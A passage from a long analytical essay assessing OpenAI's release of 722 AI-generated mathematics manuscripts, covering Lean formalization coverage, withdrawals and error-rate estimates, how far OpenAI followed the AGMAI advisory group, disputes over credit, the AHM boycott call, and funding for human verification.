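| About 60% | Families with at least one formalization | 223 of 372 |
| Around 45% | Manuscripts with some Lean code | 325 of 722 |
| 42% | Top-line results that OpenAI counts as formalized | 300 of 719 |
| 35% | Manuscripts left after removing the 38 | 252 of 722 |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI counted only formalizations of main theorems, the 38 should not be among its 300, and the right figure is 42%. If it also counted some partial formalizations, the figure is closer to 35%. The lower figure is safer because Buzzard's count considered what the code states. By that count, about 470 manuscripts had no Lean proof of their main theorem. That number should fall, since OpenAI said it would add more formalizations as it obtained them.

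None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean formalization, but this is only weak evidence that Lean works, because a single error caused all three to fail. About 58% of the manuscripts had no formalized main result, so even if Lean gave no protection, an error landing in a manuscript at random would have had a 58% chance of landing in one of those. A much better reason to trust the formalized theorems is that a kernel checked every step of their proofs. Nobody has ruled out the same kind of error in the other unformalized manuscripts, but the withdrawals don't show that those manuscripts are wrong.

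## How much of the collection is likely to be right?

Most of the collection is probably right, but OpenAI will probably have to withdraw more manuscripts. About 294 of the 722 had Lean code at release, and nearly all the doubt concerns the other 428. A reasonable guess is that 2% to 10% of those have a gap that leaves the main theorem unproved. That would be about 9 to 43 manuscripts, or 1% to 6% of the whole collection. This guess rests on indirect evidence, and the upper end is especially uncertain.

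### What the first day's corrections can show

The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts. None of the three had a Lean proof, so it is fairer to divide by the 428 manuscripts without one, which gives 0.7%. Adding the fourteen revisions makes 17 of 722, or 2.4%, but that figure is harder to interpret because the revisions ranged from replacing an outdated citation to restricting a false claim.

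All these percentages are lower bounds because they count every manuscript as checked, although OpenAI and its readers had had only one day. Suppose careful readers checked 100 of the 428 that day and would have noticed any fatal gap. Retraction Watch traced the three withdrawals to a single error, so the error rate would be one in 100, or 1%. If they checked only 20, it would be 5%. Because these estimates rest on a single error, they are very uncertain. One in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%.

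The readers also didn't choose manuscripts at random, and probably started with famous problems in their own fields. Those manuscripts may contain errors more often than average because the problems are harder, or less often because OpenAI had more reason to check them before release.

A random sample would avoid this problem, but it would have to be large. If experts checked 50 randomly chosen unformalized manuscripts and found no fatal gaps, as many as 6% of all the unformalized manuscripts could still have one. Lowering that limit to 3% would require checking about 100 manuscripts, and a single one can take a specialist weeks.

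The formalized manuscripts offer some indirect evidence about the rest. If one in ten of the model's theorems were false, OpenAI would have encountered about 33 failures while completing 300 successful formalizations, and would probably have been more reluctant to post hundreds of unformalized theorems. But the repository mainly contains the attempts that worked, and OpenAI may have started with the proofs that were easiest to formalize. Some of the 38 Lean files that prove less than the main theorem might do so because the full proof failed, although Buzzard thought they were simply unfinished.

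### Hilbert's tenth problem and the risk from dependencies

Some manuscripts can fail without an error of their own, as the two on K3 surfaces did. The most prominent manuscript at risk of this is the one on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions.

In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert asked for a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. The same question about solutions in fractions stayed open. Leech and colleagues give the example y² = x³ − 2, which has the whole-number solution x = 3, y = 5 and also has solutions in fractions, such as x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. The equation 2x = 1 has a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers, so the 1970 theorem doesn't directly answer the question about fractions.

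Mathematicians had hoped to extend Matiyasevich's theorem from whole numbers to fractions by finding an equation that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. Equations can pick out some other sets of fractions. For example, a fraction x is zero or positive exactly when x = a² + b² + c² + d² for some fractions a, b, c and d. If an equation picked out the whole numbers, you could add it to any problem to force the unknowns to be whole. A method for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which the theorem rules out. Nobody had found such an equation, and OpenAI's 62-page manuscript claims to settle the question without one.

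The Hilbert manuscript relies instead on two other new manuscripts in the collection, both still unconfirmed on 10 October. “Fontaine-Mazur modularity at the prime 2” belongs to the same area as the theorem that Wiles used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. “A pointwise 2-converse for elliptic curves with rational two-torsion” is about working out how a function attached to an elliptic curve behaves from a simpler calculation with the prime 2. The prime 2 is often the difficult case in this area because many standard arguments divide by 2. The Hilbert and modularity manuscripts are dated 6 October, the day of the release, and the 2-converse manuscript is dated 7 October, so there was hardly any time to check the final texts.

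The Hilbert result stands only if all three manuscripts are sound. If each has a 2% chance of a fatal gap of its own, and the gaps are independent, the chance that all three are sound is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%. The risk of failure is then nearly 6% instead of 2%. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

| Chance of a fatal gap in each manuscript | Expected number with a gap, out of 428 | Chance that a result relying on three manuscripts stands |
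|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 97% |
| 2% | 9 | 94% |
| 5% | 21 | 86% |
| 10% | 43 | 73% |

The second column counts only manuscripts that contain a gap themselves, so the number of withdrawals could be much higher. If each of the 428 relied on two others, a 2% error rate would lead to about 25 withdrawals instead of 9.

The gaps aren't fully independent, because the same model wrote all three manuscripts and may get the same classical theorem wrong in each. For a given error rate, this overlap makes a result that needs all three more likely to be right. If each manuscript has a 2% chance of failing, the Hilbert result's chance of being right ranges from 94%, if no two manuscripts ever fail together, to 98%, if they always fail together.

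Shared mistakes matter more for the collection as a whole. The expected number of faulty manuscripts is still nine, but shared mistakes make the actual number much harder to predict. Most likely fewer than nine would be faulty, but there is a small chance that one repeated mistake invalidates dozens.

A more serious weakness of the calculation is that it gives every manuscript the same risk. Longer proofs have more places to go wrong. If each page had one chance in 3,000 of containing a fatal error, a 62-page paper would have about a 2% chance of containing one, and a 200-page paper more than 6%. Manuscripts that others rely on may also be checked more carefully, which lowers the risk that an error goes unnoticed.

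Some headline claims combine results from several manuscripts. The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, connects the fractions that solve an elliptic curve's equation with the behaviour of a function attached to the curve. 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese guide to thirty of the best-known results, reports that families 002 and 006 together claim to prove the full formula for almost all quadratic twists of every elliptic curve with rational coefficients. A quadratic twist is a close relative of a curve; for example, 5y² = x³ − 2 is a twist of y² = x³ − 2. Neither family had a Lean proof at release, and the combined claim fails if either family's proof does. Family 006 also claims to prove Dorian Goldfeld's 1979 conjecture about these twists.

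Relying on old results is much safer. According to *OpenAI Math Collection*, the catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, the direct proofs in the Unique Games family use established theorems about which problems are hard to approximate. Other people have used those theorems for years, so someone would probably have found any mistake in them.

### One wrong proof in February

OpenAI had misjudged one of its own proofs before. In First Proof, a February test of ten unpublished research problems, the mathematicians who set the problems already knew the answers, so people could compare OpenAI's opinion of a proof with that of someone who had solved the problem. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before these mathematicians solved them. Even so, OpenAI thought a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the ten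 in a week.

The model was still in training at the time, and a main goal was to make its thinking more rigorous. According to James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, it could already solve problems 9 and 10 when the company first tried it on the set. It solved at least three more as training continued, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4.

On 20 February, OpenAI still considered five proofs likely to be correct. It had at first also trusted its proof of problem 2, but the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians convinced it that this proof was wrong.

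If those six were the only proofs OpenAI had trusted at first, one in six (17%) was wrong. With so few cases, the true rate could have been anywhere from below 1% to above 60%. The October model was newer and far stronger. OpenAI also posted attempts at all ten problems in February, whereas in October it chose what to release.

The February result is better evidence about OpenAI's checking than about the October model. Staff had verified the proofs with ChatGPT's help and still believed a wrong one was correct. In October, the company had 722 manuscripts instead of ten attempts, so it could give each one much less human attention.

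### What specialists found

Specialists' first comments were mostly about how the manuscripts read, because checking them takes much longer. Henry Wilton told Proofs and Prompts that he cared a lot about at least thirteen of the problems but had not yet studied any of the solutions in detail. From a quick look, he thought the quality of the write-ups varied wildly. He expected it to take months to check all the proofs and try to digest them.

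Some of the write-ups are evidently terrible. Melissa Lee of Monash University said in The Conversation (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the collection's solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, if he had received it as a journal editor, “it would have gone straight into the bin”.

The unclear writing is only weak evidence that the proof is wrong. Moshkovitz also found the Unique Games manuscript nearly unreadable, but its main theorem has a Lean proof. Unclear writing mainly makes errors harder to find. The absence of reported errors in a manuscript this hard to read is therefore little evidence that it is correct, because few people may have read far enough to notice one.

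Some mathematicians now treat a Lean proof as a reason to believe a result before they have read it. The August release included a theorem about games in which the players share quantum states. If the players can't always win one round, their chance of winning every round should shrink towards zero as more rounds are played at the same time. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved that the chance shrinks at least at a polynomial rate, which is fairly slow, but he couldn't prove that it shrinks exponentially. OpenAI's manuscript gives a proof that it does. Yuen wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he presumed the proof was correct, since there was supposedly a Lean version, but would need some time to digest it.

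An expert's sense of whether a theorem is plausible is not a reliable test of an unformalized manuscript. Many experts expected the Unique Games Conjecture to be false. Plausibility is no help when experts are divided, as they were over whether Thompson's group F is amenable. F is a well-known group of ways to stretch and compress a line segment, and amenable roughly means that there is a consistent way to take averages over it. In 2009 two mathematicians announced opposite answers, and neither proof held up. OpenAI's collection includes a claimed proof that F is not amenable. Xiaolei Wu, who told Proofs and Prompts that he had tried the problem many times with ChatGPT, asked how the list could contain almost all the major open problems in his field.

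Readers can also ask another AI model to look for errors, which is fast and cheap enough to do for the entire collection. But a model may exaggerate the errors it finds. In November, several people sent Frank Calegari AI analyses that pointed to "serious" errors in a separate claimed proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis by a human mathematician. Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, did not take the analyses at face value, because ChatGPT often makes serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. He still doubted the proof for other reasons. If someone used AI to check the 428 manuscripts and reported fatal errors in 100 of them, the true number could be far lower. An AI reviewer is more useful for pointing a specialist to the page that needs checking.

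Some results require less trust in the model's argument. If a conjecture fails for one finite object, such as a particular network of 40 points, anyone can write a short program to confirm the failure. A rough search by 机器之心 found about 50 families whose abstracts mention a disproof or a counterexample, fewer than the 78 that Leech and colleagues counted. But many of the counterexamples are infinite objects or high-dimensional spaces, and showing that they have the right properties takes a long proof.

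### Famous problems

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, wrote in early December that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in the last few months. In djbinder's view, the event has no precedent in the history of science.

Lean has confirmed several of the most surprising recent AI results, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture. When a model has solved problems that hard, it is much more believable that it has also solved easier ones, so the usual suspicion of a burst of claims to have solved famous problems makes little sense here. That suspicion comes from human claims, which are nearly always wrong when the problem is this famous. For example, the computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a list of more than a hundred claimed proofs that P equals NP or that it doesn't, and mathematicians have accepted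 none of them.

The number of solved problems does not measure accuracy, because an unformalized proof can appear to solve a problem and later turn out to be wrong.

### Errors in human mathematics

Mathematicians don't have a good estimate of how often their own papers are wrong. In the 1990s the computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote that, according to anecdotal evidence, as many as a third of the papers in mathematics journals contained mistakes, including incorrect theorems. Few papers have enough careful readers to test that figure. If Lamport's figure is roughly right, the October collection could be more reliable than an ordinary journal, even with dozens of faulty manuscripts.

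Withdrawals of preprints are easier to count. The WithdrarXiv dataset, compiled in 2024, contains a little over 14,000 withdrawn papers, out of about 2.5 million on arXiv at the time. That is about 0.6%, for all subjects and all reasons, including duplicate submissions. OpenAI's rate of 0.4% is similar, but it reached that rate in one day, while arXiv's withdrawals built up over 33 years. But thousands of people were looking at OpenAI's manuscripts that day, and most preprints never get that much attention. Neither rate shows how many faulty papers have not been withdrawn.

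Formalizing famous human proofs has confirmed the theorems. Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, and in 2012 he led a team that finished one for the odd order theorem, a result in group theory with a 255-page proof. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the best way to stack equal balls in 1998, but after years of work the journal's referees were only 99% certain it was correct. A formal proof settled the question in 2014. But experts had studied all these arguments for years before they were formalized, so these successes are weak evidence about papers that hardly anyone has read.

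Human mathematicians have also relied on unfinished proofs. In the early 1980s, group theorists announced that they had completed the classification of finite simple groups, and other mathematicians began to use it. But the proof for one large case, the quasithin groups, was incomplete until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap with a proof of more than a thousand pages. The theorem turned out to be true, and the results that had relied on it during those two decades survived. A reader of Calegari's blog argued in November that nobody understands the full proof of the classification even now, although mathematicians accept it.

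## Should the manuscripts have been published before review?

OpenAI was probably right to publish the manuscripts before peer review, but it should have prepared them much better. Critics objected mostly to missing credit, papers people can't follow, and the power one company now has over mathematics. Those objections would hold even if every proof were correct. The three withdrawals are relevant mainly to a narrower complaint, that OpenAI hadn't checked the mathematics enough before posting it.

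### Why not wait for referees?

Publishing before review is normal in mathematics, where papers usually appear first as preprints. Sloman, a science journalist, reported in Scientific American that the Leiden Declaration, which mathematicians issued in June, called for peer review of all papers. A preprint can still be peer reviewed later, but OpenAI skipped an earlier check by an author who understands the argument.

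Refereeing everything first would have taken years. If one specialist needs three weeks for a manuscript, all 722 would take about 42 years of full-time work, and many journals ask for two referees. The main obstacle is the shortage of qualified referees rather than the number of papers, which is about how many new mathematics papers arXiv receives in an ordinary week. Only a handful of people can referee a proof about, say, Weil classes, and they would have had to set aside their own research to work, probably unpaid, on manuscripts they couldn't discuss with colleagues.

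In the meantime, the correct results would have stayed secret. If 9 to 43 of the manuscripts have a fatal gap, that is between 16 and 79 sound ones for every faulty one. Keeping a proof secret does harm because people go on working on a problem that is already solved. Publishing a wrong proof wastes time too, but it at least lets other people look for the error.

Under a more moderate plan, OpenAI would have posted the roughly 294 manuscripts with Lean code at once and held back the other 428 until a specialist had read them or OpenAI had formalized them. This would have avoided all three withdrawals, but it would also have delayed some of the most important results, including the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, possibly for months. AGMAI preferred speed in its guidance of 29 September. Where formalization would cause unacceptable delays, it asked labs only to state clearly how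 much of a paper they had formalized.

OpenAI's general warning about unformalized results helped somewhat, but it didn't identify the 38 or so manuscripts whose Lean code left out the main theorem. A one-line status for each manuscript would have been more useful.

OpenAI also gave a larger reason for the release, which was to “push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics”. Aaronson expected such progress once people understood the papers. Neither the understanding nor the progress can start until the papers are public, but OpenAI had done little to help people understand them.

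### How far did OpenAI follow AGMAI's advice?

OpenAI wrote that it had “drawn on” AGMAI's recommendations. According to AGMAI, a clear plurality of the mathematicians who replied to its survey supported them. That could be less than half, and respondents chose whether to reply, so the survey may not represent mathematicians as a whole. It is still better evidence of what they wanted than the opinions of nine AGMAI members.

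People on both sides quoted only half of the advice. Aaronson described the release as following the recommendation of OpenAI's advisory group, which was true of AGMAI's request for prompt release but not of its first request, to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. (AGMAI is also independent of OpenAI.)

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| No more tests of advanced problems on proprietary models | Defended continuing the tests |
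| Release as soon as possible | Posted the collection a week later |
| A literature search and readable papers before release | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
| An archive that no AI lab controls, with permanent identifiers | Used its own GitHub repository and kept looking for alternatives |
| The model's name, prompts, summarized reasoning, time and cost for each result | Left the model unnamed, gave prompts and summaries for ten results, and gave an average computing cost |
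| Formalization where possible, with a clear status for each paper | Included Lean code for about 40% and a general warning about the rest |
| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | Said that it had posed about 4,000 problems in all |
| Funding for human understanding, with existing nonprofits deciding who gets it | Promised workshops, conferences and special programs, with details to follow |

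In its release post, OpenAI disagreed with the request to stop testing, arguing that it had to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields faster. It probably also kept testing while AGMAI was preparing its advice. OpenAI had reported more than 100 solved problems on 21 September and had 372 result families two weeks later, though the two counts may use different standards.

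OpenAI did slightly better on disclosure than some critics acknowledged. Leech and colleagues objected that its "reasoning traces" were only summaries, but AGMAI had asked only for summaries. OpenAI fell short by publishing ten of them instead of 372. The figure of about 4,000 attempts also comes close to what AGMAI wanted, since it had asked for the number of failures, not a list.

OpenAI therefore did draw on the advice, as it claimed, but it mostly followed the parts that were quick or easy and skipped those that required a lot of preparation or giving up control.

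By late October, AGMAI was pressing OpenAI to publish faster. On 27 October, theHigherGeometer quoted a request on AGMAI's website for immediate release. The request must have concerned other results, because the October collection was already public. OpenAI had asked certain scientists to lead work on those results and had waited for the Lean formalization, which OpenAI said was now complete. AGMAI respected the scientists but wanted everyone to have the same access, and saw “no scientific reason for delaying the release any further”. So mathematicians who had thought hard about how to release such results considered secrecy a worse problem than publishing before review.

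### Unreadable papers and unpaid work

AGMAI had asked labs not to leave the rewriting to mathematicians. It pointed out that language models can easily make a first draft much better. A lab could have a model search the literature for related ideas, then rewrite each proof with a friendly introduction and precise statements, without the private terminology that makes some AI proofs “virtually incomprehensible”. AGMAI accepted that current models might not write as well as a good human author, but it expected labs to do their best.

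The strongest argument that OpenAI published too early is that it could first have run a model over the collection again to improve the introductions and citations. Refereeing would have taken years, but this would probably have taken days or weeks, and a delay that short would have done very little harm.

Better introductions could have answered some of the experts' first questions. Dana Moshkovitz complained that the Unique Games manuscript kept mentioning earlier work without discussing why it could be used “despite impossibility results”. An impossibility result is a proof that a certain method can't solve a problem, so when a paper seems to use such a method, experts first want to know how it gets around the obstacle. A human author who knew the field would explain this in the introduction, because referees would ask. Moshkovitz could at least rely on a Lean proof, which readers of the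 unformalized manuscripts don't have.

Checking a manuscript can cost more than producing it. At a salary of $100,000 a year, three weeks of a mathematician's time costs about $5,800, roughly six to sixty times the estimated computing cost of a result. OpenAI paid for the computing, while universities, public funders and the mathematicians themselves mostly pay for the checking.

The reply that nobody has to read the manuscripts holds for most people and most of the manuscripts, but a specialist can hardly ignore a claimed solution to the problem they work on. They need to know whether it is right before they write their next paper, apply for a grant, or give the problem to a student.

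OpenAI's promise of funding is a better reply. If it pays for enough workshops and research time, it will offset some of the burden it created. But it didn't name an amount. It also said it would fund work on “major results”, which leaves out most of the collection, and it didn't say who would choose. AGMAI had wanted nonprofits with established procedures to distribute the money because it thought AI labs shouldn't direct how people come to understand the results. *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (Alonso, 2026) mentions grants and conferences as the kinds of support AGMAI had in mind.

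Meanwhile, Nellore and colleagues had started a volunteer project to rewrite the papers and were looking for people in each field who could review the new versions. Rewriting a proof is a good way for a student to learn it, so this work isn't wasted, but AGMAI had asked OpenAI to do it.

### Publicity and a closed model

In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither the model's architecture nor its training. Outsiders could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or repeatedly tested its attempts in Lean. They also could not tell whether the system was a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that works only in mathematics. In his view, such a vague report “would never pass peer review”.

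This is a weak objection to publishing the mathematics, because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on where it came from, and a reader can check it without knowing anything about the model. But it's a good objection to treating the release as evidence about AI, since other scientists have to trust OpenAI's word that most results came from a single prompt. Marcus also wrote that nothing was known about the failure rate, although OpenAI had given the number of problems it tried.

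The closed model also gives OpenAI an advantage. Until OpenAI releases it, people without access can't use it to extend the October results or work on the problems that follow from them. According to Alonso, AGMAI wanted fair access to the technology so that world science wouldn't split into tiers. OpenAI said it wanted to put these capabilities directly into scientists' hands, so the two sides disagree less about the goal than about what a lab should do before reaching it.

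OpenAI publicized the manuscripts well before they were checked. Its announcement on X had 15.2 million views when Marcus wrote about it the next day. OpenAI recorded the withdrawals on GitHub, where far fewer people will see them. AGMAI had strongly recommended that labs not use mathematical results to market their models. A reader of Marcus's post relayed a similar objection from the mathematician Bryna Kra, who disliked “math by tweet and math by press release” and wanted the results to go through normal scientific processes.

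A company that solves hundreds of open problems will get attention however it announces them, and universities also issue press releases about preprints. But OpenAI could have controlled the wording. It called the collection “new mathematical results” and put its warning about the unformalized ones in the repository. It could easily have added a sentence to the announcement saying that more than half of the proofs were still unchecked.

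### Who gets the credit?

Since August, mathematicians had accused OpenAI of failing to credit other people's work in the ten results it published on 1 August. All ten had Lean proofs, so the complaint was not about correctness.

Howlett describes one case in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One of the ten results improved the best known limit on how densely balls can pack in very high-dimensional spaces. Its proof relied on an argument that first appeared in a 2016 paper by Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, but the OpenAI manuscript presented the argument as new. Miller said OpenAI was “running roughshod” over earlier work and that the pattern pointed to research misconduct.

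Another result was the first known group that isn't sofic, meaning roughly that no sequence of simpler, finite objects can imitate it well. The key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, that Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology co-wrote. OpenAI had announced that the ten problems had “seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade”. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought the two papers counted as progress. He believed OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in the manuscript, and he blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration. OpenAI later corrected the wording.

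Miller's charge is hard to prove because misconduct normally involves intent or recklessness, and a model can reproduce an argument from its training data without anyone at the company recognizing it. That doesn't excuse the missing citation, though. A human author who rediscovers a known argument has to cite the earlier paper as soon as they learn of it, and AGMAI asked labs to follow the same rule even when a model produced the idea independently. Thom himself praised the proof as “creative and at the same time elementary”. By October, OpenAI had known about this kind of complaint for two months, which makes the incomplete citations in the new collection harder to excuse.

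The dispute over Navier–Stokes in September was more personal. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken up his method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denied having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the previous two months, but the company said his prompts could not have influenced its model.

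Outsiders can't determine where the idea came from without OpenAI's internal messages and training records. Even those might not be enough, because just hearing that an approach looks promising can save months of work and may leave no trace in the proof.

Mathematicians had reason to worry about this whether or not Buckmaster was right, because many of them now discuss unfinished ideas with a chatbot whose maker competes with them for results. *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) proposes that unpublished research should be protected by default and that nobody should exploit privileged access to other people's research. Waiting for peer review wouldn't have helped, since referees can notice a missing citation to a published paper but can't know what someone typed into a chatbot.

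### Doctoral students and their problems

Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), written by a group of researchers in symplectic geometry, describes doctoral students as the people most affected by AI in mathematics, professionally and psychologically. A student may spend three or four years on one problem, and a thesis normally has to contain something new. If a model solves the problem in an afternoon, the student keeps what they learned but may lose their thesis. An established professor can more easily move on to another problem.

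This harm is serious, but OpenAI caused it by solving the problems, not by publishing the solutions. Once OpenAI had the proofs, keeping them secret would only have made things worse for students. AGMAI could therefore ask OpenAI to stop producing such results and to release the ones it had without contradicting itself.

Aaronson thought it was untenable for AI companies to leave some mathematical problems alone. He argued that anyone may try a problem, even a hated corporation, and that a ban would soon be impossible to enforce because anyone with a subscription will have similar abilities. Alfes and colleagues also thought that blanket bans wouldn't stop the use of AI in research and might lead people to hide it. These are good arguments against a permanent ban, but they're weaker against a short pause, or against labs giving notice of which problems they are about to try, which would at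 least let supervisors avoid giving those problems to new students.

Some of the harm also depends on how universities respond. In late October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommended changing what departments reward in reviews and hiring, and prioritizing funding and training for young mathematicians. If a department gave proper credit for explaining or simplifying an AI proof, a student whose problem a model had solved could still write a thesis on it.

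### The call to stop working with OpenAI

The sharpest criticism was about power. On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) announced that he and 24 other Fields Medalists had issued a joint declaration on mathematics and AI. It described a “severe misalignment” between the technology industry and mathematics, Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. By 22 September, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it, according to Hairer.

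The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) went further. Mathematicians founded it in September to protect their subject “from the jaws of AI companies”, as AHM's *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) puts it. Members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. They can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026) counted 1,008 members on 21 October, of whom 654, about two thirds, used no AI in their research. Far fewer people have joined AHM than endorsed the Fields medallists' declaration.

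The day after the October release, AHM published a statement on its website urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (*Statements*, 2026). AHM called the release “not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power” and denied that it advanced mathematics. It also accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring AGMAI's first request. AHM didn't point to an error in any manuscript, including the sign error that led to the withdrawals that day.

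AHM's accusation about AGMAI is partly right. OpenAI did ignore the group's request to stop testing, and it did mention AGMAI prominently in its announcement. Two weeks earlier, Hairer had written that it would be naive to think AI labs wouldn't spin the group's advice to suit their publicity. But AHM left out that AGMAI had also asked for prompt release, so publishing the manuscripts is not in itself evidence that OpenAI ignored the group.

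AHM's deeper reason for its position, given on its website, is that mathematical progress needs human expertise, which people develop by thinking carefully and writing. If machines both produce and read the proofs, people may lose the ability to do either, even if every proof is correct. How likely this is depends mostly on whether people keep learning mathematics when they no longer need to prove the theorems themselves, and nobody has good evidence about that yet.

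Aaronson replied to AHM on 9 October, in an update to his post “The Mathocalypse”. He singled out AHM's sentence “Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done”, which people had widely mocked on social media. He imagined the English mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those bizarre new identities. He added that AHM's members spoke for themselves, not for all mathematicians. Aaronson wanted mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better, above all on the dangers of AI itself. But he saw no argument that leaving open problems unsolved would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers.

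Aaronson was right that nobody needs permission to prove a theorem, but his comparison with Ramanujan also helps AHM. When Ramanujan wrote to Hardy in 1913, he included many formulas and almost no proofs. Hardy wrote back to ask for proofs, and Ramanujan soon came to Cambridge, where the two worked together for years. Mathematicians can't question the model that wrote an October manuscript. Aaronson mostly addressed whether OpenAI should have solved the problems, and said little about AHM's criticism of how it published them. AHM does offer a public argument, about the loss of human expertise, though it is speculative.

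Some reports connected Terence Tao with AHM's call, including a 金融界 headline that mentioned he had reposted it. That was accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that he agreed. Tao published the statement on his blog as a guest post by AHM and added only a note on where the text came from and the use of AI to convert the file. He had introduced AGMAI's announcement in nearly the same way in September, although AGMAI was set up to advise AI companies and AHM wants mathematicians to stop working with one. He also hosted the volunteers who were rewriting OpenAI's papers. He seems to use the blog to share material from across the debate, so a guest post there is no evidence of his own view, unlike his signature on the Fields medallists' declaration.

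Mathematicians who wanted to influence OpenAI disagreed about whether talking to it would help. Hairer had joined AGMAI partly because he thought mathematicians who refused to say how labs should publish could hardly complain about how the labs did it. He also worried that refusing would let OpenAI portray them as out-of-touch luddites. Jerome Buzzi replied under Hairer's post that the companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had cared, so mathematicians should spend their energy on organizing themselves.

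The October release partly supports each of them. As AGMAI had asked, OpenAI published the results quickly, disclosed more than it had in August and promised money, but it ignored the request AGMAI had put first. The mathematicians at the Harvard summit still preferred to keep talking. Two weeks after AHM's call, Harvard CMSA recommended lasting partnerships between universities, industry and government, provided that mathematicians guide them.

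## Who checks the results now, and have labs changed how they publish?

Nobody is in charge of checking the October collection. Volunteers are rewriting the papers, specialists read the ones in their own fields, and OpenAI has promised to keep adding Lean proofs. Since late October, labs have released most of their biggest results with a Lean proof, and OpenAI now asks outside experts how to release some of its results. But labs still usually publish proofs before any person understands them.

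### Rewriting the October papers

The researchers Abhinav Nellore, Johannes Schmitt, Soledad Villar and Rachel Ward run the volunteer project oai-math-revised. They invited students, postdocs, professors and enthusiasts to improve the write-ups in the project's own GitHub repository, which also has a website for browsing the papers. To review the new versions, volunteers email the organizers and say which subject categories from OpenAI's overview they can judge.

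Many more people can rewrite a manuscript than can review one. A good student can fill in skipped steps, look for missing citations and move definitions to where readers need them. But a rewrite can introduce errors, for instance by dropping an assumption that looks unnecessary. A reviewer therefore has to know the field well enough to tell whether the new version still proves the theorem. This is close to refereeing, and the project has to recruit reviewers from the same small groups of specialists that journals do.

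The organizers set no target or deadline, so it is hard to judge how far the project has got. If 100 volunteers each finished a paper every two months, they would need more than a year for all 719. The famous results are getting attention sooner. Tao's blog published a sketch of the proof that Siegel zeros don't exist on 19 October, five days before it announced the volunteer project.

Even able readers give up on some of these texts. Justin Solomon, an associate dean of engineering at MIT, said on the podcast *Odd Lots* that he gave up on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof within the first few pages, according to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), a Chinese report on who is paying for the checking.

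### Fifteen million dollars

On 15 October, nine days after the release, the Simons Foundation (2026), a charity that funds science and mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI in their field. The effort includes some of the money OpenAI had promised. The foundation had already helped pay for Lean's development. It will invite proposals to decide who gets support, and the programme will fund workshops, conferences and work on standards for reviewing AI-assisted results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

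OpenAI pledged $5 million, plus access to models and computing. Anthropic also pledged $5 million, but 凤凰网 reports that this includes computing and use of its Claude models. If the total is a simple sum, that leaves $5 million for the foundation itself.

Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented the pledge as a response to mathematicians' anger. It may well have been, and it also added two things missing from OpenAI's earlier promise, a specific amount and an established nonprofit to distribute the money.

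$5 million would pay for about 860 careful checks, more than one per manuscript, at $5,800 for three weeks of a mathematician's time. But the programme isn't set up to pay for refereeing in bulk, and workshops may be a better use of the money, because ten specialists who spend a week on one proof can answer each other's questions.

In October OpenAI named no date for its own workshops. On 16 November it announced on its *Science* page that 200,000 researchers would get free use of its frontier models. A day earlier, in *Our new blog for science*, it had promised practical guidance for scientists, including how to check work done with AI and where a method falls short. Access to a model can help a reader understand a confusing manuscript, as when Dana Moshkovitz asked one to explain the Unique Games paper, but it doesn't give the reader three free weeks to check the work.

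### The plan of 26 October

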